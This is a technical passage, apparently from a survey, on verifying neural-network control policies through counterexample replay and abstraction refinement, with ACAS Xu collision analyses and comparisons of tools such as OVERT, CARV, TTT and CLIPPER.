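An exact solver query can either find a concrete counterexample that follows the abstract path or prove that none exists. It keeps the path's conditions and replaces the loose model with the true dynamics. In the example, the query is to find an x0 in [1, 2] with x0²/4 ≥ 0.95, and a solver that handles squares could return SAT with x0 = 1.96. For the original property, x2 ≥ 1.5, it would return UNSAT, since x2 never exceeds about 0.766. This UNSAT proves the property because the example has only one abstract path. In a larger model, it would rule out only one path among many. The exact query may be tractable for one path even if it was intractable for the whole problem, because the path fixes the order of the abstract states and often the policy's actions too.

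If the system has finitely many states, the set computation of Clarke and colleagues can determine whether a counterexample is real without a solver. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) uses the term *failure state* for an abstract state at which a path breaks, and a path without one is real. A counterexample that contains a loop can take longer to check. For example, the traffic-light model from the first section can stay on "go" for ever. A replay that starts on green finds a real step from "go" to "go", as green turns to yellow, and fails only at the next step. *Making Abstraction Refinement Efficient in Model Checking* (2010) notes that checking a periodic counterexample takes several repetitions of the loop.

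Some falsifiers search for counterexamples in a learned model of the system, then replay them on the real system to check them. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) trains a neural network as the model and, when a replay shows that a counterexample is spurious, adds constraints to exclude that counterexample from the next search. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) instead adds the failed replay to the training data and learns the dynamics again.

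Both are sensible ways to look for bugs, but neither is refinement. A learned imitation may lack some real behaviour, so finding no counterexample in it doesn't prove the real system safe. Excluding too much is also a smaller mistake in a search than in a proof. If a falsifier ruled out every move to x1 ≥ 0.95 because the replay from x0 = 1 had failed, it would miss a bug, but a verifier that did the same would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

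### Where replays go wrong

Solvers usually treat a constraint as satisfied if it holds to within a small tolerance. In the worked example, x1 never exceeds 1, but if the limit is 1.0000005 and the tolerance is 0.000001, a solver may return x0 = 2 and x1 = 1 as a violation, even with the exact dynamics.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample can give different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers published two sets of results, one of which allowed a tolerance of 0.000001. With a tolerance, however, one tool can prove a property while another returns a counterexample to it, and both count as correct. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), a counterexample is therefore correct only if it satisfies the specification with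 no tolerance. Borderline counterexamples still earn full points, but the organisers don't use them to penalise a tool that answered UNSAT. Fixing the software version and the platform makes the verdict on a borderline case repeatable, but another platform might still give a different verdict, so "undecided" seems the right label for these cases in a replay.

The deployed network can also differ from the one the solver analyses. Verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers round after every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which comes to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. Parallel hardware may also add the same numbers in a different order each time, so one input can have several possible outputs. Szász et al. built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on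 the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks fooled every verifier they tested. These were deliberate attacks, and ordinary rounding errors are usually tiny. Still, a replay should run the deployed program on the deployed hardware, because a re-implementation might not show the fault.

Simulating continuous motion adds numerical error of its own. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the property, CORA rechecks it with reachability analysis, which computes a set certain to contain the true trajectory. If this set ends up entirely inside the bad region, numerical error can't explain the violation. In the 2026 competition, CORA refuted properties of a double pendulum and an airplane this way in about six and seven seconds, respectively.

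**Near-ties between actions.** Rounding is most harmful when a policy picks the best-scoring action from a short list. One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which advises the aircraft that carries it (the *ownship*) on how to avoid another aircraft (the *intruder*). It has five advisories: a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn. In the neural version, a network scores each advisory, and the system picks the one with the lowest score.

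If two scores are almost equal, an error in the last digit can change the advisory. One second of weak turning changes the heading by 1.5 degrees. At 1,000 feet per second, that puts the aircraft about 1,300 feet off its earlier course after 50 seconds, which is more than the 500-foot separation the system is meant to maintain. The gap between the two best scores is therefore worth logging at every step. If the replay diverges from the trace at a step where the gap is tiny, the tester should try the other action before dismissing the trace as spurious.

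The trace may omit hidden state stored by the simulator or the policy. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) describes the ACAS Xu algorithms as history-dependent. In the neural version, the previous advisory determines which network makes the next decision, so a replay that restores only positions and speeds may run the wrong network. Aurora has a similar problem because its latency ratio depends on the lowest delay so far, which is not one of its inputs. A replay that starts in the middle of a connection has to set that delay.

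When replaying a counterexample, a simulator that normally draws its disturbances at random should take them from the solver's trace instead. Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't reproduce the disturbances in the trace. The same seed may also produce different disturbances after a software update, if the update changes the order in which the program draws random numbers.

Reproducing a violation shows that it occurs in the simulator, but not necessarily in the real system. Many aircraft simulations assume that a plane starts turning at the commanded rate immediately, whereas a real one has to bank first. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides code for both this simple model and an F-16 model with 16 state variables per aircraft. Running a violation through the more detailed model is a quick second check, but it doesn't show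 how closely either model matches the aircraft. That requires measurements and statistics, which the section after next covers.

### Searching backwards from a collision

The neural version of ACAS Xu was built to replace lookup tables of about 2 gigabytes with 45 networks that need only about 5 megabytes. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons, and the system switches between them according to the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same altitude. Most verification work on these networks concerns single decisions, such as whether the system orders a turn when an intruder is straight ahead.

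Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the whole system avoids collisions. They made the task as easy as they could for the policy by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. They defined a collision as the two aircraft being at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and their analysis checks for collisions once per second.

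Their method rounds the state before passing it to the networks. The first attempt rounded positions in steps of 500 feet, speeds in steps of 100 feet per second and headings in steps of 1.5 degrees. States that round to the same values get the same advisory, so the verifier can run the network once for each rounded state instead of reasoning about its neurons.

Where rounding changes an advisory, it replaces a real transition with a different one, so this rounded system is not an over-approximation. Neither a proof nor a counterexample carries over automatically to the original networks. Bak and Tran state that the original system may be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe.

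The search runs backwards, from collisions to starts. By symmetry they could place the intruder at a fixed point, flying due east. They then divided all possible collisions into 4 position squares, 11 ranges of ownship speed, 12 of intruder speed, 240 of heading, 5 previous advisories and 2 cases for vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the set of states one second earlier. This is a matrix calculation, because the motion is linear while the turn rate is fixed.
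2. It lists the rounded states in this set and runs the networks on each one, for every advisory that could have come before.
3. It keeps the states in which the network really does give the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. It repeats the process from those states, until none are left or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active. Such a state is a permitted start, so the path from it to the collision is a counterexample.

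The result is a set of starts. Bak and Tran picked a point near the middle of the set and replayed it with the original networks, without rounding. If the replay was safe, they halved one of the three step sizes, taking the sizes in turn, and searched again. They didn't test other starts in the set before refining (policy predicate abstraction, covered in a later section, also checks a single candidate), so a refinement could be unnecessary if a neighbouring start would have collided. But they prove that the loop eventually finds a real collision, provided that all the starts in some small ball lead to one through the same advisories.

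No refinement was necessary for the full range of speeds. The coarse first search usually found counterexamples in less than a minute, and replays without rounding confirmed that the collisions were real. In one, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder at 1,113. The system advises a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get away. In a more troubling one, the intruder comes from behind while the ownship is already moving clear of its path, and the advisories turn the ownship back. After about a minute the two are 254 feet apart, a collision that would not have happened without the system.

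Bak and Tran then proved that the rounded system has no collisions for a fast ownship, flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, with rounding steps of 250 feet, 50 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It does not guarantee that the original networks are safe, but it would apply to an aircraft whose software did the same rounding, under the same ideal assumptions.

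Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the rounded system was unsafe, and here they did have to refine. They kept reducing the step sizes until a replay produced a collision in the original system, with the ownship at 964.1 feet per second. The trace ends with the aircraft 498.5 feet apart, 1.5 feet inside the limit. This meets the definition of a collision, but a slightly different flight model could easily put the aircraft outside the limit.

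### How random simulation compares

To see whether ordinary testing would have found the same failures, Bak and Tran ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude and another 150 million in which the altitude difference was shrinking. They drew the starting states uniformly from the whole operating range. Collisions occurred in about one in 88,000 runs at the same altitude. With different altitudes, the rate was about one in 21 million, because the aircraft also have to reach the same altitude at the right moment.

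Nearly all of these collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. (Bak and Tran's text has it the other way round, but their averages are 133 feet per second for the ownship and 998 for the intruder.) The backward search reached much less obvious cases:

| Most extreme speed in a collision | Random simulation | Backward search |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder, same altitude | 927.6 ft/s | 390.1 ft/s |
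| Fastest ownship, same altitude | 452.3 ft/s | 881.6 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship, different altitudes | 343.0 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

The case with the slow intruder lasts 159 seconds and probably points to a specific defect. Shortly before the collision, the advisory jumps from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle to the intruder wraps from −180 to 180 degrees, so the network's input changes sharply even though the geometry hardly changes.

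However, uniform sampling is a weak way to find counterexamples. A falsifier that steers its search towards small distances would probably do better, but Bak and Tran didn't test one.

Bak and Tran also compared their method with a 2019 analysis of HorizontalCAS, a similar system with smaller networks. That analysis used a true over-approximation and took 227 processor-hours, even with both speeds fixed. At the same speeds, the rounded search cleared the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute. The comparison unfairly favors the rounded search, because only the older analysis could guarantee the safety of the actual networks. But Bak and Tran argue that the older analysis's counterexamples would have been poor guides to real failures, because an over-approximation includes so many runs that the real system can't produce.

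### Other closed-loop results for ACAS Xu

Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues proved all ten of their test encounters safe in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*. This doesn't contradict the collisions above. Each proof covers only a limited region of starting positions around one encounter, for example 5,000 feet either way in one direction and 200 in the other. The aircraft are always at the same altitude, so only 5 of the 45 networks are involved. The system also gives a new advisory every two seconds, while Bak and Tran's gives one every second. That difference in timing alone may well prevent a trace from one setup from replaying in the other.

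Sheikhi and Bak later turned the problem into a series of increasingly difficult benchmarks. They judged the hardest, in which all speeds, headings and positions vary, to be too hard for verification tools. In a million random runs of that benchmark with a straight-flying intruder at the same altitude, 0.0008% ended in a collision. When the intruder turned at a constant rate, the rate of collisions was between 0.04% and 0.06%. (The caption describes these numbers as collisions per million runs, but a count can't be a fraction, and as percentages they roughly agree with Bak and Tran's rate.) Assuming that intruders fly straight therefore leaves out most of the collisions, and the proof for fast ownships depends on that assumption.

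The networks for vertical manoeuvres have similar faults. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) analyses them over unlimited time and finds unsafe advisories in several situations. In one, the system tells the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, and then to descend instead.

All these results are about the networks, which were meant only to imitate the tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked how well five of them do so. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99% of states where the tables give no manoeuvre, but in only 57 to 70% of states where they give a turn. Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different versions, since the networks compress an early prototype. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues put the original tables at 120 million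 points in total, whereas Boniol and colleagues count nearly 90 million for each of the five previous advisories.

Boniol and colleagues also encoded the tables exactly and checked ten well-known properties from the network literature. Four of the properties fail for at least one table, including some that earlier researchers had proved for a few of the networks. They looked up each counterexample in the original tables, and every one was a genuine violation. So proving a property for the networks doesn't guarantee it for the tables. Similarly, a collision that replays with the networks may not happen on an aircraft that uses the tables, and checking this requires replaying it with the tables too.

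## Tightening the environment constraints in a multi-step query

Once a replay or an exact check has shown that a step in the counterexample is false, someone has to change the constraint that allowed it. Let T(old) be the model's current transition relation and T(new) the revised one. The revision should exclude the trace and satisfy

T ⊆ T(new) ⊆ T(old).

The left inclusion keeps the method sound, and the next section explains how to prove it. The right inclusion means that the revised model allows nothing the old model excluded, so every earlier proof still holds. A modeller can easily break the right inclusion by accident. The coarse model bounds x²/4 from below with its tangents at 0 and 2. If a modeller replaces the tangent at 2 with the one at 1, which is z ≥ x/2 − 1/4, the new bound is tighter near 1, but at x = 2 it allows z = 0.75, where the old model required at least 1. Adding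 the new constraint and keeping the old ones avoids this.

| Change to the query | What it excludes | What it costs the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Block one point | That point, or a small box around it | A new case distinction for every box |
| Split a region | Nothing, until each part gets its own bounds | At least one yes-or-no choice per step |
| Tighten an enclosure | All values between the old bound and the new one | One linear constraint per step, or a split if no single line will do |
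| Restore a dropped variable | Combinations in which it contradicts the other variables | An extra variable per step, and the constraints that tie it to the rest |
| Restore a link between steps | Runs whose steps are possible singly but not together | Often few new variables, but the solver has to treat the steps jointly |

Blocking a spurious trace rarely works when states are continuous. If the modeller forbids only the trace (2, 2, 2), the solver can return (2, 2, 1.999). Forbidding a small box around each trace helps little more. In the coarse model, the traces that end at 1.5 or above are exactly those with 2 ≥ x0 ≥ x1 ≥ x2 ≥ 1.5. They fill a volume of 0.5³/6, or about 0.021, so covering them would take more than 20,000 boxes with sides of 0.01.

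### Repairing the worked example

In the trace (2, 2, 2), x and z are both 2, but the curve x²/4 equals 1 at x = 2. The constraint z ≤ x allows this error. No other straight line gives a tighter upper bound on [0, 4], because any line that is on or above the curve at both ends is at least as high as z = x everywhere between them. Tightening the upper bound therefore requires splitting the interval.

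Splitting it at 2 and joining the curve's points at 0, 2 and 4 gives

z ≤ x/2 for x in [0, 2], and z ≤ 1.5x − 2 for x in [2, 4].

Both parts include x = 2, so the split loses no states. If x0 is in [1, 2], the policy is idle, so x1 = z ≤ x0/2 ≤ 1. The policy then adds 1 − x1, so x2 ≤ x1/2 + 1 − x1 = 1 − x1/2 ≤ 1. The query x2 ≥ 1.5 is now UNSAT. Since the new bounds still enclose the curve, the concrete system is safe too.

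An SMT solver, which handles logical combinations of arithmetic constraints, can take the two parts as an "or". A mixed-integer solver needs a switch s that is 0 for the left part and 1 for the right:

x ≤ 2 + 2s, x ≥ 2s, z ≤ x/2 + 2s, z ≤ 1.5x − 2s.

The same bound can be written as z ≤ x/2 + ReLU(x − 2), so for a solver built for ReLU networks, the repair adds only one neuron per step.

Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. Averaging the last two constraints then gives z ≤ x, which is the old bound. The split has no effect until the solver tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately, which is what takes the computing time. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues prove the related general result that splitting a region and keeping its piecewise-linear bounds leaves the enclosure unchanged, while fitting a simpler bound to each part separately never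 makes it looser.

### Letting the counterexample choose the bound

How tight the model needs to be depends on the property. If x2 ≥ 0.8 counts as bad, the repaired model is again too loose, because it allows the trace (1, 0, 1). The real successor of 1 is 0.25, so the model's lower bound is too low there. Adding the tangent at 1 as a lower bound raises x1 to at least 0.25. This needs no split, since a tangent to this curve never rises above it.

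The solver can then return (1, 0.25, 0.875). The last step of this sequence uses z = 0.125 at x = 0.25, where the curve is at about 0.016. Splitting [0, 2] at 0.25 and joining the curve's points there lowers the maximum of x2 to its true value, about 0.766. Halving the interval at 1 and then at 0.5 would have taken two splits and left the maximum at about 0.781.

*Incremental linearization* picks each new bound from the solver's last false point. *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) describes it for functions such as the exponential. If the solver's point lies off the function's graph, the procedure adds either a tangent or a pair of secants (lines through two points of the graph) to rule the point out. The secants connect the graph at the current x to the graph at points where the procedure has refined before. If a function is convex in some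 places and concave in others, a tangent is a valid bound only on part of the range, so the procedure first determines which part. Applied to the trace (2, 2, 2), with 0 and 4 as the earlier points, the procedure produces the split at 2.

*Satisfiability Modulo Exponential Integer Arithmetic* (2024) describes incremental linearization as a form of CEGAR, and solver developers are still improving it. *Revisiting Incremental Linearization for Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic* (2026) starts by modeling multiplication as a function symbol with no arithmetic meaning, and strengthens the set of axioms that the solver can add when it gives a product the wrong value.

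Tools for neural policies have mostly not used this approach. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki et al., 2021) gives one reason: existing model checkers for nonlinear systems would split every ReLU into two explicit cases at the start, which makes a network of realistic size intractable.

### Restoring variables and links

A trace can also be false because the model has lost a connection between quantities. If the coarse model had bounded z by 0 ≤ z ≤ 4 whatever the value of x, the solver could jump from 2 straight to 4. Making the bounds depend on x again removes that jump. Restoring a variable helps only if the constraints that tie it to the others are restored too. whiRL 2.0 restores every dropped input at once, but one could first restore only those whose values in the trace contradict the rest.

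Links between steps are easier to overlook. Take a system that moves by

x' = x + c,

where c is unknown but constant, somewhere in [−1, 1]. It might be a steady wind or a miscalibrated sensor. If the query has a separate c for every step, the solver can choose 1 and then −1, which gives the trace (0, 1, 0). The real system can't produce this. Reaching 1 from 0 requires c = 1, and the next state is then 2. Using one shared c for all steps removes the trace, and it even leaves the solver with fewer variables.

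Each step is possible for some c, so testing the steps one at a time would not have exposed the error. Checking the range of x would not have exposed it either, because after two steps from 0, x can be anywhere from −2 to 2 in both models. A transition relation can express the link between steps only if c is part of the state, so that (x, c) moves to (x + c, c'). The loose model allows any c' in [−1, 1], and the refined one requires c' = c.

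If the wind can change slowly, a single shared c would exclude real runs. Requiring c to change by at most 0.1 per step keeps those runs and still rules out (0, 1, 0), which would require c to fall by 2 in one step.

For example, the earlier encoding of the Pensieve model seems to lack the playback buffer rule b' = max(b − d, 0) + 4, where b and b' are the buffer in seconds before and after the next four-second chunk is downloaded, and d is the download time. With this rule, the buffer can no longer stay at 4 seconds while every chunk arrives within a second. The maximum is a ReLU, so the solver can already handle it.

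### How the cases multiply

A split applies to every copy of the dynamics in the query. With two pieces per transition, a run of two transitions has 4 combinations of pieces, and a run of ten has 1,024. A system with three nonlinear terms and four pieces for each has 64 combinations per transition and about 10¹⁸ over ten transitions. The phases of the policy's neurons multiply this number further.

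Most combinations are impossible, and solvers discard many of them in bulk. In the worked example, the state never exceeds 1 after the first step, so the solver can discard the right-hand piece. Sidrane and colleagues chose enough line segments to keep the relative error of each bound under 2%, and found that solving time depended much more on the yes-or-no variables from the network than on those from the dynamics. In *Polyhedral Enclosures*, Akinwande and colleagues tried an encoding that numbers the pieces in binary, so that 1,000 pieces need 10 such variables instead of 1,000. It cut the time for one benchmark from 520 to 354 seconds and for another from 1,949 to 1,634, which is useful but proportionally much smaller than the reduction in variables.

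Often no split is needed. The line z ≤ x is loose because it has to cover [0, 4], whereas the first state lies in [1, 2]. Bounding the curve over [1, 2] instead, with the line through its endpoints and the tangents there, puts x1 between 0.25 and 1. Bounding it again over [0.25, 1] gives x2 ≤ 0.766 without an extra yes-or-no variable. Each step now has its own relation, which only has to cover the real transitions from states that can occur at that step.

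### OVERT and polyhedral enclosures: precision set in advance

OVERT bounds the dynamics step by step in this way. To check that a system stays safe, it does the following:

1. It rewrites the dynamics as sums and functions of one variable. A product xy, for instance, becomes exp(log x + log y), after a shift that makes both factors positive.
2. It encloses each of these functions between two chains of line segments, over the range of states possible at the current step.
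3. It solves a multi-step query from the start to the current step, with the policy encoded exactly.
4. If the answer is UNSAT, it computes a box that contains all possible next states, and repeats the process over that box.

The breakpoints minimise the area between the chain of segments and the curve. For chords above a convex curve, the slope of the curve at each breakpoint must therefore equal the slope of the line between the neighbouring breakpoints. For x²/4 on [0, 4] with two segments, x/2 = 1, so the best breakpoint is 2, as in the repair above. This breakpoint reduces the area between the curve and its upper bound from 8/3 to 2/3.

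Sidrane and colleagues took 77 seconds to prove that an inverted pendulum stays within its permitted angle for 25 steps. They took 79 seconds to prove a 15-step property of TORA, a cart on a spring controlled by a rotating weight. The general nonlinear solver dReal timed out after 12 hours on the pendulum and took about 3.5 hours on TORA.

OVERT can also compute the reachable set at each step, which is more informative but slower. For a larger TORA policy, this took over 18 hours, compared with less than 9 minutes for the direct query. The direct query only has to find one violating run or show that none exists, while computing the reachable set requires finding the minimum and maximum of every state variable.

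If the answer is SAT, Sidrane and colleagues suggest using the trace to start a run of the concrete system, and they expect the run to differ little from the trace because the bounds are tight. Their experiments don't really test this. The only violations they found were in a car benchmark where every run misses the goal, so any trace would have led to a real violation. OVERT has no automatic refinement loop, so after a failed replay the user has to ask for more segments and start again.

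OvertPoly, the tool in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, combines bounds differently from OVERT. For example, a car's motion includes its speed times the cosine of its heading. OVERT rewrites this product as several functions with extra variables. OvertPoly bounds the speed and the cosine separately, lays a grid over both, and combines the bounds cell by cell into one enclosure of the product. This is faster but somewhat looser. On the car benchmark, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERT's verifier took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final reachable set was about 60% larger. Here too, the user sets the precision beforehand, and the tool doesn't adjust it in response to counterexamples.

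The policy can matter more than any of this. When Akinwande and colleagues trained a new TORA policy with the same architecture, OvertPoly's running time fell from 562 seconds to 2 seconds.

### CARV: refining where a box touches the unsafe region

Computing a new box at every step is fast, but a box gives each variable its own interval, so it includes impossible combinations of values. The next step starts from those too, so the error builds up, which is known as the *wrapping effect*. A multi-step query avoids this by keeping the variables of all its steps, but it needs more computation as the number of steps grows. The two approaches are called *concrete* and *symbolic* reachability, respectively.

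Rober and How (2024), in *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, start from the observation that a loose box does no harm if it stays clear of the unsafe region. Their algorithm, CARV, works as follows:

1. Compute the next box from the previous one.
2. If the new box doesn't touch the unsafe region, go on to the next step.
3. If it does, look back up to a set number of steps for a box that a multi-step computation has already tightened, and recompute the new box directly from there.
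4. If that doesn't clear the overlap, go back to the start and recompute a chain of boxes up to the present, in jumps of the maximum length.
5. If the box still touches the unsafe region, stop without a proof.

They compared CARV with three alternatives on a simple moving mass and on a robot that has to steer around two obstacles:

| Method | Moving mass, 30 steps | Robot, 52 steps |
|---|---|---|
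| Splitting the set of starts | 20.8 s | 540 s |
| Multi-step computations only | 29.4 s | ran out of memory |
| Multi-step computations at fixed intervals | 1.8 s, no proof | 9.7 s, no proof |
| CARV | 3.1 s | 9.3 s |

Splitting the starting states worked for the robot, but it required 648 pieces and used all 32 gigabytes of memory. CARV needed no refinement until step 35, when a box first touched an obstacle. The fixed schedule was sensitive to the choice of interval. Of the intervals from 6 to 24 steps that Rober and How tried, only 8 gave a proof, whereas CARV succeeded with every maximum length of 8 or more.

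CARV refines when a box overlaps the unsafe region, so it responds to looseness in the computed reachable set only where that looseness matters for the property. However, an overlap doesn't provide a concrete run to replay. If the system is unsafe, CARV goes through every available refinement before stopping, and returns no trace. In Rober and How's tests, failed attempts took longer than successful ones. It therefore makes sense to run a falsifier first.

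### TTT: refining as far as the time allows

Sidrane and Tumova (2024), in *TTT*, also decide where to place the multi-step computations, but without using a counterexample or the property. The user sets a time budget. In the search phase, the algorithm computes the reachable set one step from the start, then two, then three, each with a single query, until it estimates that a longer query would leave too little time for the remaining steps. It then covers those steps in jumps of about the length it has reached. Starting with the longest queries that fit the budget keeps the early sets tight, so less error carries over into the later ones.

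On two car benchmarks, Sidrane and Tumova measured looseness as the total volume of the computed boxes divided by that of the smallest boxes around a million simulated runs. Computing the boxes one step at a time took about 10 seconds and made them about 38 times too large. OVERT with a hand-tuned schedule took 400 and 378 seconds and reached looseness factors of 4.9 and 5.3. TTT took 117 and 131 seconds and reached 3.9 and 4.4. On the pendulum and TORA, the savings were smaller, between 20 and 25%.

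A larger budget doesn't guarantee tighter sets. The algorithm can also overrun its budget, because it assumes that query time grows in proportion to query length, while in the worst case it grows exponentially. TTT suits a user who wants tight reachable sets in general, perhaps to check several properties later. For a single safety property, CARV's approach seems better, because TTT may spend most of its time on steps that were never close to the unsafe region.

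### Choosing splits by their effect on the property

CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, can split the range of a state variable at any step, or the range of a neuron in the policy. It calculates how sensitive the bound on the property is to each part of the system and splits where the bound is most sensitive. It also searches each piece for a real counterexample and stops if it finds one, but it doesn't use counterexamples to choose where to split.

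Akinwande and colleagues obtained final sets that were 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller when they could split the states in the middle of a run than when they split only the starting states. Both methods used 96 pieces, and splitting in the middle of a run took about 15 to 25% more time.

CLIPPER is also much faster than its predecessors, partly because it computes bounds for many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor instead of solving mixed-integer programs:

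| Seconds to prove the property | Cruise control | TORA | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| OVERT's verifier | 111 | 984 | 16,348 |
| OvertPoly | 12 | 562 | 3,941 |
| CLIPPER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 79 |
| CORA, in *Polyhedral Enclosures* | 4.8 | no proof | no proof |
| CORA, in *Closing the Loop* | 60 | 2.0 | 13 |

The last two rows show that such comparisons can be misleading. CORA fails on two of the benchmarks in one paper but proves both within seconds in the other. *Polyhedral Enclosures* notes that CORA's performance depends on its settings, which probably explains most of the difference. CORA's lead on the car is still plausible because its sets can tilt as the car turns, while CLIPPER has to enclose the reachable states in an axis-aligned box at each step and split more often to compensate.

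A verifier can also narrow the region that needs tight bounds by combining the states reachable from the start with the states that could still lead to a violation, as in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026). In the worked example, the coarse model can reach x2 ≥ 1.5 only if x0 and x1 are both at least 1.5. For x0 in [1.5, 2], a single line above the curve is enough to show that x1 ≤ 1, so no violating run remains.

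## Checking that a tighter model still covers the real system

A refinement is sound if it keeps every real transition. Written out, the condition T ⊆ T(new) is

for all x and x': if T(x, x'), then T(new)(x, x').

A solver can check the refinement by searching for a pair that satisfies T but not T(new). An UNSAT result proves the refinement sound. If the result is SAT, the solver returns a real transition that the new model forbids. If the old model already contains T and the refinement only adds constraints, only the new constraints need checking. In the worked example, a new upper bound on z is sound if x²/4 satisfies it for every x to which it applies. This check is usually much easier than the safety query because it involves a single transition and, if the safety query encodes the policy exactly, no network.

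### A constraint that hides a real failure

Suppose again that x1 ≥ 0.95 counts as bad, and that the coarse model returns the spurious step from 1 to 1. A modeller samples values of x up to 1.8, finds that x²/4 never exceeds 0.45x in those samples, and adds the constraint z ≤ 0.45x. The policy is idle for x0 in [1, 2], so x1 = z. Since z is now at most 0.9, the query is UNSAT.

But the concrete system moves from 2 to 1, which violates the property. The new constraint forbids this step because it requires z ≤ 0.9 at x = 2. It removes the real successor of every start above 1.8, including all the violating starts, which are those above about 1.949. The check for exceptions would have caught the mistake, because it looks for an x in [1, 2] with x²/4 > 0.45x, and x = 2 is one.

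The faulty model also gives UNSAT for the original property, x2 ≥ 1.5, which does hold. A correct verdict is therefore not evidence that a refinement was sound.

A simulator's failure to reproduce a counterexample doesn't justify a constraint either. The failed replay from x0 = 1 justifies removing only the pair (1, 1). If the environment is random, it may not justify even that, since an event with a 1% chance per run fails to appear in 300 runs about 5% of the time. Excluding a transition requires a reason it can't happen, such as a bound derived from the dynamics.

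### Proving a bound from the formula

When the dynamics are given by a formula, calculus is often enough to check the tighter model. The valid repair from the previous section was z ≤ x/2 for x in [0, 2]. The gap between this bound and the curve is x/2 − x²/4 = x(2 − x)/4, and neither factor is negative on that interval, so the curve never rises above the bound.

For more complicated functions, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses certified Taylor expansions, which replace a function near a point c with its tangent at c plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error. A bound on the second derivative gives the size of the interval. At c = 1, the tangent to x²/4 is x/2 − 1/4, and the error is (x − 1)²/4, which lies between 0 and 1/4 on [0, 2]. Adding 1/4 to the tangent gives x/2, the same bound as before.

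*Interval arithmetic* evaluates an expression on whole ranges instead of single numbers. For x in [0, 2], both x/2 and x²/4 lie in [0, 1], so their difference comes out as [−1, 1]. This range is too wide to prove that the bound x/2 never falls below the curve x²/4, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated. Splitting [0, 2] into smaller intervals narrows the range but never completes the proof, because the bound touches the curve at x = 2 and any interval ending there still gives a range that extends slightly below zero. Rewriting the difference as x(2 − x)/4 proves the bound without splitting. Loosening the bound to x/2 + 0.01 also allows a proof, using 100 intervals of width 0.02.

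Sidrane and colleagues add a small gap of this kind to every bound in OVERT so that rounding errors can't push a bound across the curve. OVERT finds its breakpoints numerically, but an error in a breakpoint only loosens an upper bound on a convex curve.

### What dReal's tolerance does and does not guarantee

An SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic can search for exceptions automatically. No algorithm can decide every such query exactly once formulas may contain the sine function. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by allowing a small numerical tolerance δ in one of the two answers. This is the theory behind dReal:

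- "Unsat" means that the formula, exactly as written, has no solution.
- "δ-sat" means that the formula has a solution once its constraints are relaxed by δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

If both statements are true, the solver may return either. Every variable must also have a bounded range.

In a refinement check, "unsat" proves the constraint sound, whatever the value of δ, but "δ-sat" doesn't establish whether it is sound. The bound z ≤ 0.45x has exceptions on [1, 2], so the solver must answer "δ-sat". The bound z ≤ x/2 has no exceptions on [0, 2], but the solver may still answer "δ-sat" because the bound touches the curve, which gives the relaxed formula a solution for every δ.

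A gap larger than δ removes the ambiguity. With δ = 0.001, the solver must return "unsat" for the bound z ≤ x/2 + 0.01. To confirm that a bound is wrong, one can ask the solver for a point where the curve exceeds the bound by at least 0.01. A "δ-sat" result then guarantees a point where the curve exceeds it by at least 0.009.

Gao and colleagues argue that "δ-sat" is useful in itself for safety queries, because a system that a tiny perturbation would make unsafe is hardly safe in practice. That argument doesn't apply to refinement checks, where a bound that touches the curve is simply tight.

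All this assumes the solver has no bugs. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can produce logical proofs of its answers, which a separate theorem prover can check.

A refinement that introduces new variables needs a slightly different check. For example, the split in the previous section added a switch s, and each real transition only has to satisfy the constraints for *some* value of s. An exception is then a transition that violates the constraints for *every* value of s. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) extends the method to such queries. Often the modeller can avoid these queries by specifying the right value of s for each x.

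### Certifying an approximation over a whole region

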